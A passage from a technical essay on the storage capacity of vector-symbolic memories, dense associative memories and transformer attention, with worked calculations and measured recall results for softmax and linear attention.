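For ten pairs and d = 1,000, this is about 5 × 10²¹ items. Requiring 99% accuracy lowers the number, but it is still more than ten billion. Schlegel and colleagues kept the number of summed vectors at ten and measured how long the vectors had to be as the list grew. They confirmed the exponential growth for all the methods they compared.

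This exponential doesn't describe what the trace stores, which is still 1,000 numbers. The list stores each item separately, so ten billion vectors with 1,000 entries each would take ten trillion numbers. A longer list makes each answer more specific, since picking one item out of ten billion takes 33 bits and picking one out of a thousand takes only 10. Ten answers from the longer list come to about 330 bits, or a third of a bit for each number in the trace.

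The trace records which items from a known list are present and how they are paired; the items themselves are stored in the list. For 30 pairs drawn from a list of 1,000 items, each with 1,000 entries of +1 or −1, the trace supplies about 300 bits once the keys are given, compared with a million bits in the list.

We can see the division by changing one part and leaving the other alone:

- If we delete the row for "circle" from the list, no trace can return a circle any more, although every trace that contains one is unchanged. The clean-up memory returns the runner-up, or nothing if it requires a minimum score.
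- If we subtract green bound with circle from a trace, that one pairing disappears. The list still contains the circle, and so do any other traces that include it.
- If we replace every vector in the list with a new random one, old traces become unreadable, even though they contain exactly the same numbers as before.

Plate's example sentences show that comparing an imperfect retrieved vector with a list of candidates can identify the right item. In a simulation with 512 dimensions, each person's vector combined shared features, such as "person", with a random part unique to that person. When the cue was for the eater in "Mark ate the fish", Mark scored 0.62, John 0.47 and Paul 0.41. The scores are close because the three vectors share features. Plate calculated that the right person scores highest with a probability of at least 0.996 against three other people, and 0.984 against a hundred.

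"Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" contains the shorter sentence "Mark ate the fish". Retrieving the eater directly from the longer sentence's vector gave Mark a score of 0.27, only slightly ahead of Paul's 0.23. Retrieving the inner sentence first worked better. That sentence scored 0.63, well ahead of its rivals, and the clean-up memory replaced the noisy version with its own perfect copy. Retrieving the eater from that copy gave Mark 0.62 again. The improvement came entirely from the clean-up memory, which had to contain the vector for "Mark ate the fish" in advance.

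Chunking gets around the limit on pairs in the same way. To store a sequence of eight letters, Plate splits it into three short groups and adds one vector for each group to the list as a new item. The trace for the whole sequence then only needs to hold three group vectors. Sequences can be any length, but each new group adds a row to the list. Kanerva proposes a similar arrangement, in which a working memory of 10,000 dimensions combines at most ten vectors at a time and a separate long-term memory holds everything else. At that length, Frady and colleagues' formula would allow about 300 pairs, with 99% accuracy and a list of 1,000. Kanerva chose a much more cautious limit, based partly on George Miller's finding that human short-term memory holds about seven chunks.

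Reading a trace also requires the keys. Without them, the simplest method is to test every pair of items, which takes about half a million tests for a list of 1,000. The problem can be much harder when the trace contains other noise. According to *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery*, recovering even one code vector from a noisy sum is NP-hard for random binary linear codes, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

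The list of candidate vectors can also be generated by a rule instead of filled with random numbers. Comparing a noisy vector with M stored vectors of length d takes M × d multiplications, which is slow for a long list. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) uses a rule that makes this search much faster. In its tests, a load counted as within capacity only if every pair was retrieved correctly in all 30 random trials. By this measure, the capacities of the structured and random lists were within a factor of two of each other. A rule can also save space, since a computer can regenerate the vectors when it needs them. But the system must still record what each vector stands for, such as a circle for row 417, and this record grows with every item.

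## Exponential capacity in dense associative memories and its cost in parameters

The energy of Hopfield's network depends on the squares of the dot products between the network's state and the stored patterns. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) replaced the square with a steeper function, which raised the number of random patterns that d neurons can hold from a fraction of d to a power of d. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) used the exponential function and reached about 2^(d/2) patterns, or 10^15 for 100 neurons. Researchers call such networks dense associative memories or modern Hopfield networks. The 10,000 connections among 100 neurons can't hold that many patterns, so the patterns must be stored somewhere else.

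### How a steeper energy suppresses cross-talk

The new energy is E = −Σ F(x), where x is the dot product of the network's state with one stored pattern and the sum is over all stored patterns. Choosing F(x) = x² gives Hopfield's network, apart from constants. Neurons still update one at a time, and each takes whichever value gives the lower energy.

The eight-neuron network with patterns A, B and C could get stuck when it started from A with neuron 1 wrong, because neuron 8 sometimes flipped first. The table compares squares with cubes for the same states. A lower energy means a larger sum.

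| State | Dot products with A, B and C | Sum of squares | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with neuron 1 wrong | 6, −2, −2 | 44 | 200 |
| A repaired | 8, 0, 0 | 64 | 512 |
| A with neurons 1 and 8 wrong | 4, −4, −4 | 48 | −64 |

With squares, the wrong flip raises the sum from 44 to 48, so the network accepts it. With cubes, the same flip lowers the sum to −64. Flipping any other neuron except neuron 1 also lowers it, so the network can only repair the pattern. Fourth powers work too: the sum starts at 1,328, rises to 4,096 if neuron 1 flips, and falls to 768 with the wrong flip. Krotov and Hopfield attribute the failure with squares to the function falling off too slowly around a memory, which lets several poor matches together outweigh one good match.

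### From steepness to capacity

When F(x) = x^p, flipping a neuron changes every dot product by 2, so F changes in proportion to its slope, which is proportional to x^(p−1). Each stored pattern therefore pushes the neuron toward its own value with a strength of about x^(p−1). If the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern's dot product is d, so it pushes with strength d^(p−1). Another random pattern has a dot product of about √d, so it pushes with a strength of about d^((p−1)/2) in a random direction. For d = 1,000, the stored pattern pushes 32 times as hard as a random one when p = 2, 1,000 times as hard when p = 3 and 32,000 times as hard when p = 4.

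The pushes of n rivals add up like random steps, to about √n times a single one, so they match the signal when n is around d^(p−1). This estimate needs one correction, because a steep function gives extra weight to the rivals with unusually large dot products. They multiply the variance of the noise by c = 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2p − 3), which is 1 for p = 2, 3 for p = 3 and 15 for p = 4. From there the argument is the same as for the Hopfield network, and a typical pattern stays exact up to

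n = d^(p−1) / (2c ln d).

For d = 1,000 this gives 72 patterns with squares, 24,000 with cubes and 4.8 million with fourth powers. Krotov and Hopfield derived the formula, and Demircigil and colleagues proved it for a slightly different update rule. If every pattern has to be exact, the limit is p times lower, because the n patterns together have nearly d^p entries that could flip. The growth as d^(p−1) was already known from work by Baldi and Venkatesh and by Gardner in the 1980s, according to *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues, 2025).

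With F(x) = e^x, the correct pattern contributes e^d, while a typical other stored pattern contributes only about e^√d. For d = 100, that is e^100 against e^10. The combined contribution of the other patterns is also small by comparison. Each contributes about 1.54^d on average, so 2^(d/2) ≈ 1.41^d of them contribute about 2.18^d in total, compared with 2.72^d from the correct pattern.

Storage first fails when two patterns nearly coincide. As in a Hopfield network, two patterns that differ in a single neuron can't both be resting points. Among n random patterns there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a chance of d/2^d of differing in exactly one neuron. As in the birthday problem, such pairs turn up once n² approaches the number of possible states, 2^d. The limit is therefore 2^(d/2), which Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, describe as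 the square root of the number of states. Demircigil and colleagues proved that if n grows exponentially with d at any lower rate, the probability that all patterns are resting points tends to 1.

At d = 100 the limit is slightly too high. A set of 2^50 random patterns would contain about 50 pairs that differ in one neuron. For a 99% chance of containing no such pair, a set could have at most about 1.6 × 10^13 patterns.

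### Every pattern or a typical one

Fifty bad pairs among 10^15 patterns hardly matter if the goal is to recover most patterns. Albanese and colleagues calculated that a typical pattern stays a resting point up to about 1.96^d stored patterns, compared with 1.41^d when every pattern must be a resting point. In their simulation, 22 neurons stored about 140,000 patterns, one in thirty of all possible states, and after one update the state's average overlap with its starting pattern was still nearly 1.

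The average overlap does not reveal every failure, because a pattern with one wrong neuron out of 22 still has an overlap of 0.91. At that density, about half the patterns have a stored neighbour that differs in one neuron, and the two patterns in such a pair cannot both be stable.

Requiring an ordinary Hopfield network to retrieve all of its stored patterns exactly, rather than most of them, halves its capacity, but in dense associative memories with exponential capacity the same requirement can change the exponent. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, derived both limits for real-valued patterns in a memory whose update returns a softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns. The energy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and for large d nearly all of that sum comes from either the correct pattern or the other patterns combined.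 The capacity threshold is the load at which the other patterns' combined contribution overtakes that of the correct one.

If each pattern has d entries drawn from a bell curve and the exponential is steep enough, a typical pattern can be retrieved with up to e^(d/2) patterns stored. Retrieval of every pattern is guaranteed only up to 2^(d/4) stored patterns, and numerical estimates put the true limit for retrieving them all close to that number. For d = 100, e^(d/2) is about 5 × 10^21 patterns and 2^(d/4) is about 34 million.

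The gap arises because Gaussian patterns differ in length. A pattern's score with itself is its squared length, so a short pattern has a weak signal. The formulas imply that the patterns that fail first have about half the average squared length. When patterns have 100 entries, only about seven in a million are that short, but a set of 34 million contains a couple of hundred of them, and they are far more likely than the rest to be outscored by another pattern. If all patterns have the same length, the two thresholds are equal.

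If the patterns have equal lengths, there is also no upper limit on how many the network can store, because a steeper exponential always allows more. However, the network can then recover each pattern only from a smaller region around it. This unlimited capacity is possible only because real-valued entries can have unlimited precision, and storing more patterns takes more precision. Dividing the scores by √d, as transformers usually do, makes the exponential less steep, so the exponent in the number of patterns grows with √d instead of d. At d = 100 and the same constant of 1, this allows e^10, or about 22,000 patterns.

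Capacity for real images is far below these figures. *Phase Kernel Lifts Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) measured capacity as the largest number of stored images at which one update from a noisy image recovered the right one, within a fixed error, at least 90% of the time. The standard exponential memory failed with ten stored images, even on colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Differences in vector length are a likely cause here too, since a bright image can have a larger dot product with a dark image than the dark image has with itself. With normalised scores, the standard memory reached 870 of these photographs. The paper's own version, which first passes each entry through a nonlinear function, reached 500 without normalisation and 5,000 with it, but it still stores a row for every image.

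### Damaged cues and the sphere-packing limit

Chou's limit from earlier applies to a memory of any design. If a fraction δ of a cue's entries may be wrong, Chou showed that the number of items can grow no faster than 2^(d(1 − h)), where h = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). Demircigil and colleagues' theorem also covers damaged cues, and its growth rate turns out to be exactly half of Chou's. For d = 100, leaving out slower-growing factors in the theorem, the figures are:

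| Wrong entries in the cue | Exponential memory, all patterns | Sphere-packing limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 10 | 98 million | 6.5 × 10^16 |
| 25 | 690 | 3.5 million |

The comparison favors the exponential memory, because its theorem covers only random damage, while Chou's limit applies to memories that must correct every error of the given size. The exponent is again halved because of the birthday effect. Random patterns sometimes fall close together by chance, while the packing limit assumes that they are spread out perfectly. Even with a quarter of the cue wrong, the exponential memory can hold 690 patterns, far more than the 14 that a Hopfield network of this size can hold with perfect cues.

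A network that stores pairs of cues and targets can have more resting points than items that can be looked up, because the number of different cues is limited. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) studied a network with several layers of d neurons, where each item has one pattern in every layer. Each added layer increases the exponent of the capacity by roughly d ln 2. For two layers, this kind of calculation gives about 3.8^d items that are resting points of the whole network, but a single layer can represent only 2^d different cues. Beyond that number, some cue must belong to two targets, and Agliari and colleagues show that the two targets' contributions then cancel.

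### What the patterns cost

In the usual implementation, computing the energy requires the dot product of the state with every stored pattern, so the patterns have to be available. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) makes this explicit by adding a second group of neurons, the hidden units. Each hidden unit belongs to one pattern, and the d weights that connect it to the original neurons are the entries of that pattern. The number of patterns can't exceed the number of hidden units, so for a power p the capacity is the smaller of about d^(p−1) and the number of hidden units.

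For d = 100, storing 2^50 patterns takes 2^50 hidden units and 1.1 × 10^17 weights. Each weight is +1 or −1, so at one bit each they take up 14 petabytes. Each evaluation of the energy reads every weight.

Not counting hidden units, the capacity per neuron rises from 0.14 patterns in a Hopfield network to 10^13 in a dense associative memory. The capacity per weight hardly changes. A dense memory that stores its patterns as a list needs d weights per pattern, so at d = 100 it holds 0.01 patterns per weight however many patterns it contains. A Hopfield network of the same size holds about 0.0014 with the outer-product rule and 0.02 with the best possible weights. The list stores 1 bit per weight, half of Gardner's limit of 2 given in *An attractor neural network architecture with an ultra high information capacity* (2015), but its weights need only one bit of precision.

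A cleverer design could reduce the storage by at most about half. Specifying a set of 2^50 random patterns takes about 51 bits per pattern, rather than the 100 in the list, because the order of the patterns doesn't matter. Any memory that can store an arbitrary set of this size therefore needs at least 5.8 × 10^16 bits.

### The same memory as a list and as a tensor

With a power function, there is a second way to write the memory, and it looks nothing like a list. Krotov and Hopfield use a tiny example with three neurons, x, y and z, and four patterns. The third neuron should be +1 when the first two differ and −1 when they agree:

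| x | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 |

The outer-product rule gives every pair of neurons a weight of zero, because the contributions from the four patterns cancel. Hopfield's network therefore stores nothing about these patterns. The cubic network stores all four with only three neurons.

Stored as a list, the cubic memory consists of these twelve numbers. To complete x = −1, y = +1, it compares the two possible values of z. The state with z = +1 has dot products of −1, 3, −1 and −1 with the four patterns, and the cubes of these products add up to 24. With z = −1, the cubes add up to −24, so the memory correctly sets z to +1.

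The cube of a dot product is also a sum of products over triples of neurons, so we can add up all the patterns' contributions to each triple in advance. The result is a tensor, which is like a matrix but with three indices, and here it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries. Each entry is the product of three neurons' values, summed over the four patterns. The six entries that involve three different neurons are all −4, and the other 21 are zero. The sum of cubes for any state is then 6 × (−4) × xyz, or −24xyz. For x = −1, y = +1 and z = +1, this is 24 again.

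The two versions agree on every state, so with the same update rule they give the same answers and have the same capacity. The first stores the patterns separately, and the second superposes them. The −4 in the tensor is the sum of four contributions of −1, one from each pattern. Kelly, Mewhort and West's proof about MINERVA 2, the model of human memory from the opening section, uses the same algebra because that model cubes the similarity between a cue and each record.

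Presenting cues and recording answers therefore cannot, on its own, show which format a memory uses. A capacity figure gives a minimum size, because a memory that returns 24,000 arbitrary patterns of 1,000 entries must contain nearly 24 million bits. The figure does not determine how those bits are arranged. The formats respond differently when stored values are changed. Erasing the second row of the list removes one pattern and leaves three intact, whereas erasing the value −4 from the tensor removes all four.

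Knowing every entry of the tensor might still not be enough to recover the stored patterns. The same 27 entries are also the exact sum for four other patterns: (−2, −1, −½), (−2, 1, ½), (2, −1, ½) and (2, 1, −½). This ambiguity is less common in three-index tensors than in matrices. Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem in 1977 which implies that if the stored patterns are linearly independent, no other set of the same number of patterns has the same three-index tensor. Four patterns on three neurons cannot be linearly independent. A cubic memory can therefore preserve the identities of a few superposed patterns even when none of its stored numbers belongs to a single pattern.

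The tensor saves no space at its own capacity. For d = 1,000, with each symmetric entry counted once, the exact-storage formula gives:

| Power p | Patterns | Numbers in the list | Numbers in the tensor | Bits per tensor entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 72,000 | 500,000 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 24 million | 170 million | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.8 million | 4.8 billion | 42 billion | 0.12 |
| 5 | 690 million | 690 billion | 8.3 trillion | 0.08 |

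The list is at least seven times smaller in every row. The last column fits a belief that *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* describes as widespread but unproved, that memories of this kind can store at most a fraction of a bit per weight. (Gardner's 2 bits require the best possible weights instead of a sum over patterns.)

The exponential memory also has an exact superposed form. Because each neuron is +1 or −1, the energy can be written with one coefficient for every subset of the neurons, and each coefficient is a sum over all patterns. For d = 100, this form needs 1.3 × 10^30 coefficients, compared with 1.1 × 10^17 numbers in the list of patterns.

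Hoover, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Associative Memory Through the Lens of Random Features*, built an approximate version with a fixed size. They pass each pattern through a set of random functions to get a long vector, then add the vectors together. The dot product of two such vectors approximates the exponential similarity of the original patterns, so the sum can replace the list of stored patterns, and a new pattern changes the existing numbers without adding any. In one demonstration, 200,000 numbers replaced 20 colour images of 12,288 numbers each, about a fifth fewer. The approximation is best for cues close to a stored pattern and gets worse as the exponential becomes steeper. With steep functions and patterns of 100 or more entries, it returned nearly random energies, and using more random functions did not help within the sizes they tried. The exponential capacity comes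 from this steepness, so the fixed-size version is least accurate in the settings where the list can hold the most patterns.

Even when a memory is written as a list of rows, a row need not correspond to a single item. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 rows on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and the networks learned the rows during training. With a low power, the rows looked like fragments of digits, and several of them contributed to each answer. With powers of 20 or 30, many rows looked like whole digits, and a single row could determine the answer. The architecture was the same in both cases, with one hidden unit per row, so finding separate rows in a trained network does not show that each one stores a separate item.

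### Hidden units shared between memories

If every pattern needs its own hidden unit, capacity can grow only as fast as the hidden layer. In *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026) removed this restriction by letting several hidden units be active at once. Each hidden unit is on if its input exceeds a threshold and off otherwise. N_h hidden units have 2^N_h combinations of on and off, nearly all of which can be resting points if the network has many more visible neurons than hidden units.

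Suppose there are 50 hidden units and 5,000 visible neurons, with random weights. When some hidden units are on, the visible neurons take on the sum of those units' weight vectors, up to a constant factor. Each hidden unit then measures how much of its own vector that sum contains. Long random vectors are almost at right angles, so the result is about 1 for a unit that is on and about 0 for one that is off, with an error of at most about 0.1. The threshold is ½, so its distance from both values is about five times that error. A bound derived by Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues puts the chance that any unit in a given combination switches wrongly below one in 50,000.

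So 250,000 weights produce about 10^15 resting points, or 4.5 billion per weight. This is consistent with the count of 51 bits per pattern because the patterns are not arbitrary, but are all sums of the same 50 vectors, which the paper calls basic memories. A designer can choose any 50 vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another, and that choice fixes all the other patterns. According to Krotov and Hopfield, an earlier network with exponential capacity was similarly limited to specially engineered patterns.

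A Hopfield network also has resting points that are mixtures of its stored patterns, but they count as errors, whereas here the mixtures are the memories. Whether this is reasonable depends on the data. The network stores combinations of a few components very efficiently, but it cannot store any other pattern.

Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues also trained the weights to bring the resting points as close as possible to real images. With 50 hidden units, 60,000 handwritten digits led to 57,913 different resting points, while earlier designs with as many hidden units could store at most 50 patterns. The network has 39,200 weights and the images contain 47 million pixel values, so it reproduces them only approximately. A classifier trained and tested on the recalled digits still reached 98% accuracy, compared with 99% on the originals. With 500 hidden units, 50,000 colour photographs led to 49,982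 different resting points, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 88% on the originals to 56% on the recalled versions, so a photograph can have its own resting point without being recalled accurately.

A resting point near an image does not show that the network stored that image. When the researchers presented digits that were not in the training set, the network settled into new resting points that kept the distinguishing details of each. They count this as generalisation, which is an advantage for many uses but a problem for counting stored items. The identity matrix has a similar problem, because it returns every vector but has stored none. The weights hold general information about handwritten digits, and the cue supplies up to 50 bits that identify the particular digit.

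## Attention as retrieval from a list and from a superposed matrix

Most language models are transformers, networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector. Attention is the operation that carries information from one token to another. It works like an associative memory that fills up afresh with every text. Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query is the cue, and the value is the target that belongs to the key. Retrieval takes three steps:

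1. Take the dot product of the query with every key, and divide each result by √d.
2. Apply the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. Every key now has a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. Multiply each target by its key's weight, and add them all up.

A transformer layer usually has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. Each head keeps its keys and targets as a list that grows with the text, so attention with softmax is an itemised memory.

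### A Hopfield network with the same formula

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, derived the same formula from the exponential memory of Demircigil and colleagues. They let the neurons take any real value, took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit. Apart from constants, the energy is

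E = −(1/β) ln Σ e^(β x·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ,

where ξ is the state, x is a stored pattern, and the sum runs over all stored patterns. The slope of this energy is ξ minus an average of the patterns, weighted by the softmax of β times their dot products with ξ. One full step downhill therefore replaces the state with that average. This is attention in which every pattern is both key and target, the state is the query, and β is 1/√d.

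β is an inverse temperature, so a low β means a high temperature. The keys for Paris (1, 1, 1, −1), Cairo (1, 1, −1, 1) and Lima (1, 1, 1, 1) from the opening section show its effect. Given Paris as the cue, their dot products are 4, 0 and 2. With β = 0.5, which is 1/√d for these vectors, the exponentials are 7.4, 1 and 2.7. With β = 2 they are 2,981, 1 and 55. The table gives the weights on Paris, Cairo and Lima, in that order, after one update and after repeating the update until nothing changes:

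| β | Cue | After one update | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 |
| 0.5 | Cairo | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 |
| 0.5 | Lima | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 |
| 2 | Paris | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 |
| 2 | Cairo | 0.00, 0.98, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.98, 0.02 |
| 2 | Lima | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 |

At the low temperature, each city has its own resting state. At the high temperature, all three share one resting state, a blend in which Lima has the most weight whatever the cue was. But a single update at that temperature still gives the right city the most weight.

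### Separation and capacity

Whether a pattern gets its own resting state depends on its separation Δ, which Ramsauer and colleagues define as the pattern's dot product with itself minus its highest dot product with any other pattern. All three cities have Δ = 4 − 2 = 2. When a pattern and its resting state are close enough, the distance between them is at most 2e(n − 1)M·e^(−βΔ), where M is the length of the longest pattern. For Paris at β = 2, this limit is 0.40 and the actual distance is 0.04. At β = 0.5 the limit is 8, which is more than the distance between any two cities, so it doesn't guarantee that the resting state is near Paris.

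For the capacity result, a pattern counts as stored if it lies in a sphere with a single resting state to which every point of the sphere converges, and if the spheres of different patterns don't overlap. For random patterns of equal length, Ramsauer and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

n = √p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends mainly on β and on the length of the patterns. The growth is exponential, but the guarantee is weak for short vectors. With β = 1, p = 0.001 and patterns of length √(d − 1), it promises about 11 patterns at d = 75 and about 10^30 at d = 1,000.

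These figures need a much larger β than transformers use. With keys of 64 random ±1 entries and β = 1/√64, a query equal to one of the keys gives that key an exponential of e^8, or about 3,000. The exponentials of about 1,800 other keys add up to the same amount, so the matching key gets half the weight in a list of that size. That can still be enough if the other targets are random, because they mostly cancel and leave noise about 4% as long as the correct target's contribution.

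### Blends in place of items

Similar keys are harder to tell apart. If two keys with 64 entries of ±1 differ in two places, their separation is only 4. At the usual β of 1/8, a perfect cue for one of them gives it 62% of the weight and the other 38%. A 99 to 1 split would need a β nine times as large. Ramsauer and colleagues show that when several patterns resemble one another but not the rest, the network has a resting state near their average, which they call metastable. Even a network that starts exactly at one of the similar patterns ends up there.

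Individual retrieval fails here because no cue brings back one member of the group without the others. The patterns are still stored, since each has its own row and raising β makes them retrievable again. An itemised memory can therefore hold items that are not individually retrievable with its current settings.

Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, located the change from blends to single items for 16 random patterns with d = 64 entries, scaled to length 1. In a version of the update with added noise, the change was gradual and centred on β between 5 and 10. They estimate that it happens at β = √d, or 8, because chance dot products between such patterns are about 1/√d, and the softmax starts to distinguish keys when β times that size reaches 1. They also show that a single resting state is guaranteed when β times the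 square of the pattern matrix's largest singular value is below 2. For the three cities this means a β below 0.29, which is cautious, since the cities still share one blend at 0.5.

Blending is common in trained models. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it takes to make up 90% of each head's weight in BERT, an early transformer. In the lower layers, the count for many heads was more than half of the tokens in the text. In the last layers, the count for most heads was between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens, which is 16 to 64 in a text of 512. These weights come from a single update, so they don't show where the heads would settle if the update were repeated.

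### Where the match with Hopfield networks is loose

Dehghani calls the equivalence exact for the update itself, but it requires every key to be its own target. When targets differ from keys, attention is still a softmax lookup, but its output need not be a step toward a resting state. Ramsauer and colleagues let targets differ from keys, but each target is a fixed linear function of its key. A transformer computes keys and targets with separate matrices, so a target can contain information that its key lacks. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) works out what a layer would look like if it took one downhill step on an energy. The layer would have to reuse its query and key matrices to compute the output, which ordinary transformers don't have to do.

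Attention's stored patterns also change with each prompt, while a Hopfield network keeps the same set throughout. Zhao (2023), in *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory*, models the worked examples in a prompt as stored patterns that the learned matrices create for each prompt. Under Zhao's bound on the retrieval error, adding an example can make the answer worse if it competes with one that already matches well.

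A transformer doesn't settle, either. It applies each layer once, then moves on to a layer with different weights. According to *Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (2026), repeating a trained attention step until it converged reduced retrieval accuracy to near chance, while the output of one step kept useful information about the query. Settling also erases the difference between the cues in the cities example at β = 0.5. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, trained an attention layer to clean up a noisy token using the other tokens in a prompt. The trained layer took a single downhill step, and its answer was better than an exact copy of any stored token.

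Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, explains when a blend is the better answer. The keys are noisy copies of hidden archetypes, the kind of data that Agliari and colleagues gave to Hopfield networks, and the query is a new noisy copy. Suppose there are 100 archetypes with 1,000 entries and 16 examples of each, which agree with their archetype in 74% of the entries. Alemanno's formulas then give three ranges of β:

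- Below about 0.013, examples of the other 99 archetypes drown out the right ones.
- Between 0.013 and 0.085, attention pools the examples of the right archetype. The output approaches their majority vote, which would get nearly 99% of the entries right.
- Well above 0.085, almost all the weight falls on the example closest to the query, and attention returns that example, errors included.

The usual scaling, β = 1/√1,000 or about 0.032, is in the middle range. Repeating the update usually spoils the result, because the state drifts to one of the stored examples. In a simulation with 4,000 neurons, letting the state settle recovered the archetype only when the examples agreed with it in at least about 86% of their entries. Real images fit this picture less well. On handwritten digits, accuracy was highest at values of β above the middle range.

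In the full Hopfield network, the hidden units that represent the stored patterns take time to respond. Ordinary attention also simplifies this, by taking the limit in which they respond instantly and keep no trace of earlier scores. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) kept the trace, making each layer's scores a running average of its own and those of earlier layers. This reduced the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of a small GPT-2 model from 22.87 to 20.70, but that of a model with the newer LLaMA design only from 14.49 to 14.29. The gains don't show that the models minimise an energy, because Masumura and Taki use different weights for reading and writing, so the proof that the energy always falls no longer holds.

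### Removing the softmax

Without the softmax, each target's weight is the dot product of its key with the query. A matrix built by the outer-product rule returns the same output, so attention can use such a matrix in place of the list. This version is called linear attention.

Linear attention can therefore discard each pair after adding it to the matrix, which stays the same size however long the text is. Softmax attention can't save memory this way, because an exact superposed form of its exponential needs a vastly larger array, as it did for dense memories.

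Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced linear attention to systems that Schmidhuber designed in the early 1990s. In these systems, a network with slowly changing weights learns to write outer products into the rapidly changing weights of another network. The matrix in linear attention is also temporary, holding the associations of the current text, while the matrices that produce queries, keys and values persist.

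Schlag and colleagues also tested capacity by training memories with 64-entry keys to return the targets of randomly paired symbols. Errors began at about 60 pairs. When functions lengthened the keys to 128, 256 or 384 entries before storage, errors began only as the number of pairs approached those lengths. Softmax attention did better than all of these memories, although it also had trouble converging with more than 500 pairs.

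If the whole returned vector has to be accurate, the limit should be near the key length, since only that many keys can be at right angles to one another. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) finds a limit of the same scale by comparing the total noise with the signal. If the answer only has to score higher than the other candidates, the 2n ln n threshold allows about 350 random pairs in a 64 × 64 matrix with the best weights.

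### Measured recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used this looser criterion. Their models read a sequence of random key and target tokens, drawn from 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible targets, and then had to name the targets of several keys. A linear-attention layer whose matrices contained S numbers in total learned to retrieve about S/32 pairs, or 32 pairs for S = 1,024. Changing the number of other parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, or dividing S differently among heads, had little effect. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of pairs grew. Softmax attention solved the task in every setting compared.

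Picking one target out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so S/32 pairs amount to 0.375 bits per number, before subtracting anything for wrong answers. This is about half the 0.72 bits that the 2n ln n threshold implies. One likely reason for the gap is that the layer must write each pair as it arrives, while the best weights are computed from all pairs at once.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) measured the same kind of recall in Mamba, another model with a state of fixed size. Accuracy followed the chance that a bell-curve score centred on x exceeds √(2 ln V), where x depends on the size of the state and V is the size of the vocabulary. The threshold √(2 ln V) is the earlier estimate of the highest wrong score, applied here to a trained network. In a simplified model with several stacked layers, accuracy depended only on the total size of the state.

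Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted a capacity of about 3,600 pairs for a layer of the size used in language models, which implies a state of roughly 130,000 numbers. They trained single layers on 4,096 pairs in a text of 16,000 tokens. Plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 pairs, and a variant called DeltaNet retrieved 3,442. A softmax layer with keys and targets of 1,024 entries would keep about 33 million numbers for the same text, some 250 times the 130,000.

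Language models trained in the ordinary way use little of this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave two models a passage followed by its exact repetition, and counted how often they predicted the next token of the repetition correctly:

| Test | Softmax attention | Linear attention (DeltaNet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens, ordinary training | 95.4% | 56% |
| 4,096 tokens, ordinary training | 33% | about 50% |
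| 4,096 tokens, after training to copy | 100% | 99.8% |
| 8,192 tokens, after the same training | 3% | between 62% and 99.8% |

The 50% is about what DeltaNet scored without seeing the passage beforehand, so it gained almost nothing from its memory. Training DeltaNet to copy corrected this without enlarging its state. At 8,192 tokens, the text is longer than any the softmax model trained on. The model still has every token in its list but can no longer find the right ones.

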